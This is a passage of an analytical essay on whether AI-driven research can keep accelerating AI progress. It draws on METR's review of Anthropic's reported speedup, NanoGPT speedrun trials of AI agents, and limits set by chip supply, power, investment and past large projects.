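Equal steps on the index correspond roughly to equal multiplications of effective compute. If the old pace amounted to tenfold growth in effective compute a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast amounts to about 80-fold growth.

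The result depends on how one analyses the scores. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 with other analysis choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the field's earlier progress look better than it was and hide some of the acceleration. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

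According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be the most useful part for judging whether the loop is about to stall.

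Anthropic described its research speedup more modestly in public than in private, even though it had a reason to look successful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public during the review, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In an August report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

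The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models from mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the factor-of-two threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

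### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic also reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer per day was steady from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. Anthropic warns that this increase overstates the gain in productivity.

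Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, researchers could complete eight times as many projects. The gain is smaller if, now that code takes less work, they also write it for things that were not worth the effort before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

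Staff estimates are higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in which the median estimate was about four times as much output with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this could mean AI is as useful to staff as having four hours to work for every one they have now, including time spent thinking and in meetings. It calls a gain that large very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

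METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI has added to research labour. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain one unit of capability a year, half from more computation and half from better software. If the pace has doubled and computation still supplies half a unit, software now supplies 1.5 units. METR attributes about 80% of the extra unit to AI, so without AI, software would supply only 0.7 units. AI has therefore made software progress about 2.1 times as fast. If λ, the exponent for adding researchers, is 0.7, that speedup is equivalent to roughly tripling research labour.

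A threefold gain is less than Anthropic's staff reported but more than Kwa's minimum. However, the calculation is sensitive to METR's main estimate. If the overall pace rose only 1.3-fold, AI made software progress about 1.4 times as fast, which takes about 1.7 times as much labour.

### What $10,000 of AI research buys

A company's records mix the work of people and AI, but a trial can show what AI achieves alone. In July, METR (2026) published a trial based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest has produced at least one method that companies now use widely, the Muon optimiser, which controls how a model's parameters change during training.

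METR first estimated what progress costs when people make it. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which improved the time by 9.8% in total, had taken them about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code changes and discussions, then raised its estimates to match the contributors' reports. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

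METR then had six AI models try to beat the record from March 2026. Each had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%.

METR compares AI with people using the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. It was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. With larger budgets, people do better. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would produce an improvement of about 4%, compared with the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 achieved. But the horizon depends heavily on that rate. If a 1% improvement takes $1,000 of human labour, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it takes $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

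Not all of the confirmed gains were useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached it. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data, but described most of the AI's work as "fiddling with knobs".

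The trial probably understates what AI can contribute. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would waste less on them, though it doubts this would raise the maximum improvement. The starting record already contained some improvements made by AI, so fewer were left to find. People working with AI might also achieve much more than either could alone.

METR's data on people are more encouraging for a self-improvement loop. The labour needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the standard growth equation, this means β was close to zero, or that ideas had hardly become harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of past labour are very uncertain.

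The contest also shows that progress can continue on a fixed number of chips. Many of the early gains came from copying known methods, but from January 2025 most contributions were original, and over roughly 15 months they cut the training time by 57%, making training about 2.3 times as fast. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that researchers can find more small-scale improvements if they look for them. But part of the gain came from using the chips better, which cannot continue for long.

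### Improvements within reach

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a simple explanation for why AI makes quick early gains but gets poor results with larger budgets. It compares an AI that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly takes all the apples it can reach and then stops, while people carry on with the higher ones. The paper lists the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and the mathematician Terence Tao among those who have said that AI contributes to frontier research but picks only the low-hanging fruit.

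Suppose there are 100 possible improvements to a training method, each worth 1%, and an AI can find ten of them. One copy of the AI would make training about 10% more efficient. A thousand more copies would add nothing, because they would find the same ten. People can find any of the 100 at the same cost each, so with enough money they would find more than the AI. A new model that can find fifteen would add the five that the first model couldn't find.

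Progress therefore jumps with each new model and then stalls. In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated from a loose reading of the evidence that AI could advance the best existing solution by about a month of professional work before getting stuck.

The stall then matters less than how soon a better model gets past it. The AI company Prime Intellect tested this on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of time. In May, its AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 cut the number of steps by 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930.

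Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on this kind of task. Opus 4.8 got down to 3,018 steps in three days. Claude Fable 5 beat that within its first day and reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, about 9% below the human record from May. A newer model may have seen published solutions in training, a problem METR found when it started some of its runs from an older record. Still, the comparison fits the apple-picking model and suggests that AI systems' reach was growing quickly.

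Some improvements would be small even if AI systems could take them as far as possible. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. That is about a third of an order of magnitude, while software as a whole might still provide around ten orders of magnitude.

Anthropic regularly asks its newest model to make a piece of training code run faster. Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If the whole gain came from using the chip better, the original code cannot have used more than 2% of the chip's capacity. Code that experts have already brought to 50% could become at most twice as fast that way, however capable the AI is.

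Whole training methods have much more room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues quote a figure that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. But they expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help less with new model designs, because a company sometimes has to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether a design works at full scale. AI could therefore use up the improvements in areas with the least room first, and progress could then slow.

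### How the choice of axes can create diminishing returns

The same results can look like steady progress or a stall, depending on the scale of the graph's spending axis. In METR's trial, the newer models improved by roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, at least into the thousands of dollars. These results form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same distance, but on an ordinary axis they rise steeply and then flatten.

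Suppose an AI finds improvements worth 0.3% for the first $1,000 and another 0.3% with each doubling of its budget. The total reaches 0.6% at $2,000, 0.9% at $4,000 and 1.2% at $8,000. The last 0.3% costs $4,000, four times as much as the first. A company that doubles its budget every few months still makes steady progress, but progress almost stops if the budget stops growing. A flattening curve therefore shows diminishing returns to each dollar, but predicting when progress will stall also requires knowing how spending will grow.

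Measures of capability raise a similar problem. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored so far above Anthropic's earlier models that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asks whether the jump was real. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's index and may tune its models to the benchmarks in it, which would raise their scores above those Epoch AI would give them. Ramez Naam, who earlier argued that complexity would limit self-improvement, reportedly used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale. Such a conversion can make the jump look larger or smaller, so the converted score alone is weak evidence of either acceleration or diminishing returns.

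METR's factor of 1.9 also depends on the scale. Measuring in tenths of a point would not change it, but stretching the upper end of the scale would. If a point near the top takes less extra ability than a point lower down, a model can gain points faster without improving faster. Checking for this would require a measure whose units mean the same thing at every level, such as the amount of computation a standard training method would need to match each model.

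Model size may also explain part of the jump. Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new, larger class of Anthropic models, and if the company increased computation far more than usual for it, later models could return to the old trend. The released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview, but Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also had data on training computation that outsiders lack, so its conclusion that computation does not explain the acceleration deserves more weight than guesses from public scores.

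### Faster research and compounding research

AI could speed up research once, or it could keep speeding it up. If it doubles the speed once, three years of research produce six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the speed instead doubles every year, the same three years produce two, four and eight years' worth, or fourteen in total. Both cases produce two years' worth in the first year, so they look identical at that point.

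METR's estimate covers roughly one such year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The doubling could instead be a one-off gain from handing AI the work it does most easily, in which case the extrapolation wouldn't hold.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is growing. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without more chips, and METR's result does not show that it would. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but AI systems doing research also need chips to run on. If Anthropic gave them many more chips, part of the speed-up attributed to AI depended on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computation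 companies use to run AI systems for research.

A better model is also not necessarily better at improving AI. Liu and colleagues distinguish the system that changes from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. A company could use the same improver to produce one better model after another, but the process compounds only if the improver also gets better.

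One way to test whether later models are better at improving AI is to give successive models the same starting point and budget, and compare their improvements. METR's NanoGPT trial did this on a small scale. Opus 4.1 found no improvement, while Opus 4.8 found one of 1.5%, so the later model was better, at least on this task.

For the loop to sustain itself, those improvements must also make the next model better at improving AI. Since one point on the capabilities index takes about 15% more effective compute, the whole improvement Opus 4.8 made would add only about a tenth of a point, even if it carried over to large models. A company would have to combine nine or ten gains of that size to add one point. It can run many more searches than METR did, and on many more parts of the training process, but the trial provides no evidence that a single AI researcher is close to sustaining the loop.

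In the apple-picking model, the loop can compound or die out, depending on how quickly the gains shrink from one generation of AI to the next. AI companies also make their models more capable by training them with more computation, so a long series of gains could come from new chips without any compounding.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. At the current pace, effective compute grows by about two orders of magnitude in a year, so if METR is right, a ceiling within that range is unlikely. A ceiling four or five orders of magnitude away could still not show up in Anthropic's data, because logistic growth hardly slows until it gets close to its ceiling.

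## What the industrial base can supply

If an AI needs more computation to keep improving itself, it can improve no faster than industry supplies that computation. A company can copy a better algorithm to all its machines within a day, but the factories that make new chips and the power stations that run those chips take years to build.

### The supply chain behind an AI chip

A chip factory, or fab, makes AI processors by printing circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. For the finest layers, it uses machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of memory chips. Before the chips can run, builders must also put up a data centre, connect it to the grid and find a source of power.

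ASML can make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110 a year. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that even both increases would not fully meet demand. Some chipmakers have already expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*.

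If ASML kept increasing its production of machines by 30% a year, its annual output would take almost nine years to grow tenfold. Growth of five orders of magnitude would take 44 years, by which time ASML would be making 6.5 million machines a year. Chip production can grow faster than this for a while, because the machines last for years and accumulate in fabs, and because chipmakers can buy upgrades that get more out of the machines they have.

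TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, is short of both manufacturing and packaging capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes and CoWoS, its method of packaging processors with memory, were in short supply in the third quarter. In July, TSMC said it saw no bottleneck to its expansion in general but called packaging capacity tight, according to *台积电：人工智能相关需求极其强劲* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of its earnings call.

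TSMC now has nearly 25 construction projects under way, the most in its history. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the October call, a newly announced fab in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2028, and TSMC's second Arizona fab will start in the third quarter of 2027. The Arizona building is already finished, but production has to wait until TSMC installs the equipment.

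Companies other than TSMC make most memory chips, but they compete with TSMC for ASML's machines. ASML names memory as one source of growing demand for its machines, so making more memory could leave fewer of them for making processors.

In January 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's use at tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses. JP Morgan projects that companies will build 122 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2030, according to INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*.

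The table combines these figures with lead times from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025).

| Stage | Recent scale | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | About 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 | 12–18 months for delivery |
| Chip fabrication and packaging | Nearly 25 TSMC projects under way | About 2 years to upgrade a fab, 4–5 years to build a new one |
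| Data centres | 122 gigawatts projected for 2026–2030 | 1–2 years, or up to 3 for the largest |
| Power plants | Tens of gigawatts in use by AI | 2–3 years for a large plant |

Companies can sometimes beat these times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such a project would normally take one to two years. But even a fast builder depends on others for chips, transformers and a grid connection, and the data centre is useless until it has all three.

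In late 2026, supply is tightest in advanced chip fabrication and packaging. Over the next few years, ASML's machines are likely to be the tightest constraint, because the new fabs will all need them and ASML already expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Suppliers also have reason to be cautious about expanding, because if the boom ends they are left with the cost of idle factories. Nordqvist notes that ASML has to commit money before it delivers, while its customers can still change their plans.

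### How fast computation is growing

The AI computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, it grew roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's new Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in its sales figures for the quarter ending in July.

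At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, each order of magnitude takes about two and a half years, so five orders of magnitude take more than twelve years. At the 2023 rate, they would have taken just over six years.

Even 2.5-fold yearly growth in computation is much faster than the growth of the factories behind it. ASML plans to make 30% more machines a year, and TSMC's revenue in dollars is on course to rise 44% this year (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). Better chips explain part of the difference. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, so 2.5-fold growth in computation takes only about 1.7-fold growth in spending. Much of the rest probably comes from fabs making AI chips instead of chips for phones and other products.

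That shift can happen only once. If AI chips take up half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, for example, giving them the rest would only double the number made. After that, AI computation could grow only as fast as factories expand and chips improve. If factory output grew 1.4-fold a year and chips improved 1.5-fold, computation would grow 2.1-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take a little over three years.

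JP Morgan's projection implies a similar slowdown. Adding 122 gigawatts to the 10 or so in use at the start of 2026 would increase AI's power supply about 13-fold in five years. If chips keep doubling their operations per joule every 2.7 years, as they have in the past, computation would grow about 48-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Growth would be slower if some of the new data centres do other work. At 2.5-fold a year, computation would grow 98-fold over the same period.

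Individual data centres have grown faster than the total. Their size is usually given in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000. It had reached 300,000 by June 2025, and if the trend has continued, it is now about 1.3 million.

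This is 3.3-fold growth a year, which is possible only because companies are putting a growing share of their chips in the largest sites. On this trend, the largest site had about 3% of the world's 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Putting every AI chip in the world there would have made it about 35 times as large. Concentrating chips could therefore increase the compute for the largest training runs by at most about one and a half orders of magnitude, and no company is likely to come close to that.

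### What more money can add

Companies could speed up all of this by spending more, but they already spend a noticeable share of the world's income. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (Storm, 2025) puts planned investment in data centres at $5 trillion for 2026 to 2030, an average of $1 trillion a year. The world produced $74 trillion of goods and services in 2019, according to Open Philanthropy.

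| Annual AI investment as a share of 2019 world output | Increase over $1 trillion a year | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | none | 0 |
| 10% | 7-fold | 0.9 |
| 25% | 19-fold | 1.3 |
| 100% | 74-fold | 1.9 |

World output has grown since 2019, but even a 50% increase would add less than 0.2 to each figure in the last column. The world now invests about a quarter of its output in everything from housing to roads. Higher spending can therefore add about one order of magnitude, and could not add much more than two even if it took all of world output. If AGI requires five more orders of magnitude of effective compute, most of them will have to come from cheaper chips, better software or a much larger economy.

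Simple extrapolations reach this limit quickly. The cost of training the largest models grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2016 and 2023. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extends this trend to $60 billion for a single model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, and describes the 2035 figure as implausible. That figure would be 8% of the world's 2019 output.

### Running out of GDP

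The economist Basil Halperin uses this to argue for long timelines in a forthcoming paper, *Running out of GDP*. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, he argues that AI may not raise productivity fast enough to pay for the growth in investment that further progress needs.

If investment in AI starts at 1.4% of world output and grows 1.7-fold a year, it would reach 10% of output in about four years and 100% in a little over eight. The world economy grew much more slowly before 2019, taking 19 years to double, or less than 4% growth a year. Once AI investment reaches the largest share of output that people are willing to spend on it, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If that share is 10% and chips keep getting 1.5 times cheaper each year, increasing computation by five orders of magnitude would take about 22 years instead of twelve and a half.

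One reply is that better AI will raise economic output, which will pay for more chips. This economic loop could make AI progress accelerate even if the software loop alone could not.

However, the loop has to be much stronger to sustain growth in AI spending than to make AI a good investment. Suppose each doubling of AI spending raises world output by 5%. Increasing spending from $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year would then raise output from $74 trillion to about $87 trillion, so the world would gain $13 trillion a year by spending an extra $9 trillion. But a second tenfold increase would take spending to $100 trillion and output to only about $102 trillion, leaving almost nothing for people to live on. For spending to keep growing without using up world output, output has to grow nearly as fast.

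So far, AI has not come close to producing the economic gains needed to pay for AGI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. AI that could do most jobs would have a far larger effect, but the gains would help pay for AGI only after companies had nearly built it.

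The loop can also work within one company, where it looks stronger. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year. A company can sustain this growth for years while its revenue is still tiny compared with the world economy. However, most of the money that AI developers spend still comes from investors rather than customers.

### What slower growth in computation would do to AI progress

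Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in computation would delay AI. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Their model reduces to

growth rate of time horizon = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computation

Here k is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training computation rises by 1%. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, with research effort now measured in computation for experiments instead of labour. Algorithms then improve only as fast as experiments grow. If growth in computation halves, growth in the time horizon halves.

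If the returns are 1, algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as computation. When computation grows 2.5-fold a year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 6.25-fold a year and gains an order of magnitude every 15 months. If growth in computation slows to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year and takes 34 months to gain an order of magnitude.

To test one part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so only computation should affect their performance. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training computation over about four orders of magnitude. The slope was similar in both families. The line flattened slightly at the top, which could mean that extra computation helps less as models grow.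 But the largest Llama models had less training data for their size than the smaller ones, and correcting for this made the line straighter.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. If the past trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but with the projected slowdown, this would happen in 2033. AI that succeeds four times out of five would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for this harder goal because more of the progress it requires would come after growth has slowed.

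The result depends on the assumption that only computation limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out self-sustaining acceleration from AI labour. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is evidence against research progress being strictly proportional to computation, unless extra chips for AI researchers explain that speed-up.

Genewein and colleagues instead assume that software progress does not depend on investment. They expect cheaper chips and better software to keep cutting the computing cost of any given AI task at least fourfold a year, even if investment in hardware stopped growing. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, software progress would slow too, and costs would fall more slowly.

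### Strained finances

A shortage of money may slow investment long before spending reaches 10% of world output. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies as a group would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to pay for new data centres, which they could previously fund from their own earnings.

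The gap between spending and earnings can widen quickly. Suppose a company earns $100 billion and spends all of it on data centres. If its earnings grow 20% a year and its spending 70%, it has to raise $50 billion in the first year, $145 billion in the second and more than $300 billion in the third. It can do this only while lenders and shareholders are confident that AI will pay off. If they lose confidence, its spending can grow only as fast as its earnings. Computation would then grow 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

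Investors also have to wait longer to learn whether larger projects pay off. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computation adds about a year to the time from planning a project to using it, as companies move from renting chips to building data centres and then to paying for new fabs. Cautious investors check the returns at each level of spending before moving to the next, so longer projects slow the growth in spending. In 2025, OpenAI's stock of computation was worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects this around 2035.

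Epoch AI's best guess is that each step adds a year of delay, though it says four months is also plausible. Better early measures of AI's value would also shorten this delay, because investors could commit to the next step before the last one is finished.

*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It argues that unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding cannot keep up the present pace beyond then, and repeating this decade's growth in training computation would take until about 2050. Storm goes further and argues that the strategy of adding ever more computation must fail and that the investment bubble will burst.

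A crash would hurt AI less than it would hurt investors, because the data centres and power stations would still exist and whoever bought them cheaply could use them for research. But chips wear out or become obsolete within years, and suppliers that had lost money on one expansion would hesitate before the next. A crash could therefore delay AGI by several years if AGI needs much more computation, but it would matter little if existing models and chips are nearly enough.

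### Factories that build factories

Halperin's argument would fail if machines could do the work of expanding the economy. Robots run by AI could build factories, power stations and more robots, and output could then grow as fast as the robots multiplied. Such an industrial explosion would extend the chip production loop to everything industry makes.

The first gains might not need robots. If AI told people exactly what to do, average manual workers might become about twice as productive and badly run firms about three times as productive. If AI had also taken over office work, the number of people available for manual work might double. Together these changes would multiply physical output by only about ten, and all three figures behind that estimate are guesses.

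Further growth depends on how quickly robots and factories could double in number. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had invested all of that value in new buildings and equipment, they would have doubled what they had in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to one year.

A second estimate assumes a humanoid robot as capable as a good manual worker. At today's prices, it could earn back its cost in about five months. Limited factory capacity would raise the payback time to a year or two, and cheap AI labour in the factories would lower it to about a year. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

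The doublings could also get faster, because products usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. In most industries, production has to double between one and ten times before costs halve, and three doublings is typical across the economy. If robots followed that pattern, the time it takes to double the number of robots would halve after every three doublings. Physics does not rule out very fast replication, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in favourable conditions, and fruit flies in days.

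Five orders of magnitude take about 17 doublings. How long that would be depends heavily on the starting point and the rate of learning.

| First doubling | Doubling time halves after | Time for five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 doublings | 6 years |
| 1 year | 5 doublings | 9 years |
| 2 years | 5 doublings | 18 years |
| 1 year | never | 17 years |
| 6 years | never | 100 years |

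Doubling every year is slower than the 2.5-fold annual growth AI computation has already achieved. An industrial explosion would therefore not speed up chip production at first. Its main advantage is that growth could continue after AI had used up its share of today's economy.

The two-year estimate for American factories is probably too short for the whole economy, because factories rely on mines, railways and power stations, which have their own expensive equipment and would also have to multiply. The estimate is also an average, so some industries would take longer. If most factories can double in a year but an advanced chip fab takes four, the supply of chips will limit the number of robots, unless AI finds a simpler way to make chips. ASML's machines are an extreme case because each depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers.

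The learning rates come from industries that grew gradually, and they would have to hold over an enormous range. Manufacturers have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. About 100 trillion could run on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, if each used as much energy as a human body. That is nine orders of magnitude more, and nobody knows whether costs would keep falling over even half of that range. Animals such as fruit flies can replicate fast, but robots would need chip fabs to replicate, and animals don't.

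Economic growth has sped up before, although mostly over centuries, which gives some support to the idea that it could do so again. Open Philanthropy points out that early doublings of the world economy must have taken millennia, while the latest took less than two decades.

The most serious problem with relying on an industrial explosion to reach AGI is timing. The explosion requires AI that can do nearly all physical work, as well as the planning and engineering behind it, and such AI would probably already count as AGI. The explosion could therefore carry AI far beyond human level, but it could not supply the computation needed to reach human level. Before AGI, AI can speed up only parts of production, for example by designing chips, planning construction or directing human workers.

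### A speed limit that could become a ceiling

The supply chain sets no fixed maximum on computation. ASML can make more machines next year than this year, and fabs and power plants can expand too. As long as industrial output keeps growing, it limits only how fast a self-improvement loop can run. Genewein and colleagues expect such obstacles to eventually turn accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve, but they do not know when.

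The speed limit could still delay AGI by decades, depending on how much effective compute AGI requires. The next table shows the wait for different requirements, measured from today's leading systems. Cotra's medium- and long-horizon estimates fall between three and seven, and her evolution estimate is near ten.

| Growth per year | 3 orders of magnitude | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation 2.5-fold, software 3-fold | 3 years | 6 years | 8 years | 11 years |
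| Computation 1.5-fold, software 3-fold | 5 years | 8 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| Both 1.5-fold | 9 years | 14 years | 20 years | 28 years |
| Computation 1.5-fold, no software progress | 17 years | 28 years | 40 years | 57 years |

The first row combines the present growth in chip sales with the usual estimate for software, which gives 7.5-fold growth in effective compute a year, somewhat less than the tenfold that forecasts often assume. The second and third rows assume that investment stops growing and that computation increases only because chips get cheaper. They differ in whether software keeps improving at its own pace or slows down with the hardware, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies. For a requirement of five orders of magnitude, the two rows differ by about six years.

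The longest waits in the table also assume that chips keep improving for decades, which would probably require a replacement for silicon. If chips stopped improving and factories stopped expanding, there would be a fixed limit on how much AI computation industry could supply. Sales have grown so fast that the world's stock of AI computation is only slightly larger than one year's sales at the current rate. If sales stayed at that rate and chips lasted five years, the stock would level off at about 4.6 times its present size, a gain of two-thirds of an order of magnitude. New chips would then only replace old ones, and any further growth in effective compute would have to come from software.

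## What societies will and can build

Factories and power stations expand only while people keep approving and paying for them. AI progress could therefore stall because societies cannot organise a project as large as AGI requires, or because they could build it but choose not to. The history of very large projects is relevant to the first possibility, and the politics of 2026 mostly to the second.

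### The size of past projects

The largest American technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). That is about 2.5% of the roughly $32 trillion the American economy produces in a year, although some of the money goes abroad. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year.

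| Project | Share of national output in the peak year | Compared with AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | one-sixth |
| Apollo programme | 0.4% | one-sixth |
| AI in the United States, 2026 | 2.5% | – |
| British railways, 1847 | about 7% | 3 times |
| American military, 1944 | nearly 40% | 15 times |

AI is already far larger than the two projects people most often compare it with. But Britain spent about three times AI's current share of output on railways in peacetime, and the United States spent about 15 times that share on the Second World War. AI spending could therefore rise by about half an order of magnitude if a society treated AI as Britain treated railways, and by about 1.2 orders of magnitude if it treated AI as a war. Suppliers might not be able to turn the money into chips that quickly.

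Large projects are also hard to run. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and the roughly 400,000 people who worked on Apollo formed 80 billion. If every pair had to consult each other, nobody would have time for other work. Organisations avoid this with hierarchies and fixed specifications. If each manager supervises ten people, 400,000 people need about six levels of management, and a project ten times larger needs only one more.

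Poor coordination usually makes projects late and expensive without stopping them. *How Big Things Get Done* (Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, 2023) reports that only 8.5% of some 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. Nuclear power stations went over budget by 120% on average, but solar farms by only 1%. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders improve with practice, whereas each nuclear station is enormous and often differs from the last. An AI data centre is more like a solar farm because it contains rows of identical racks.

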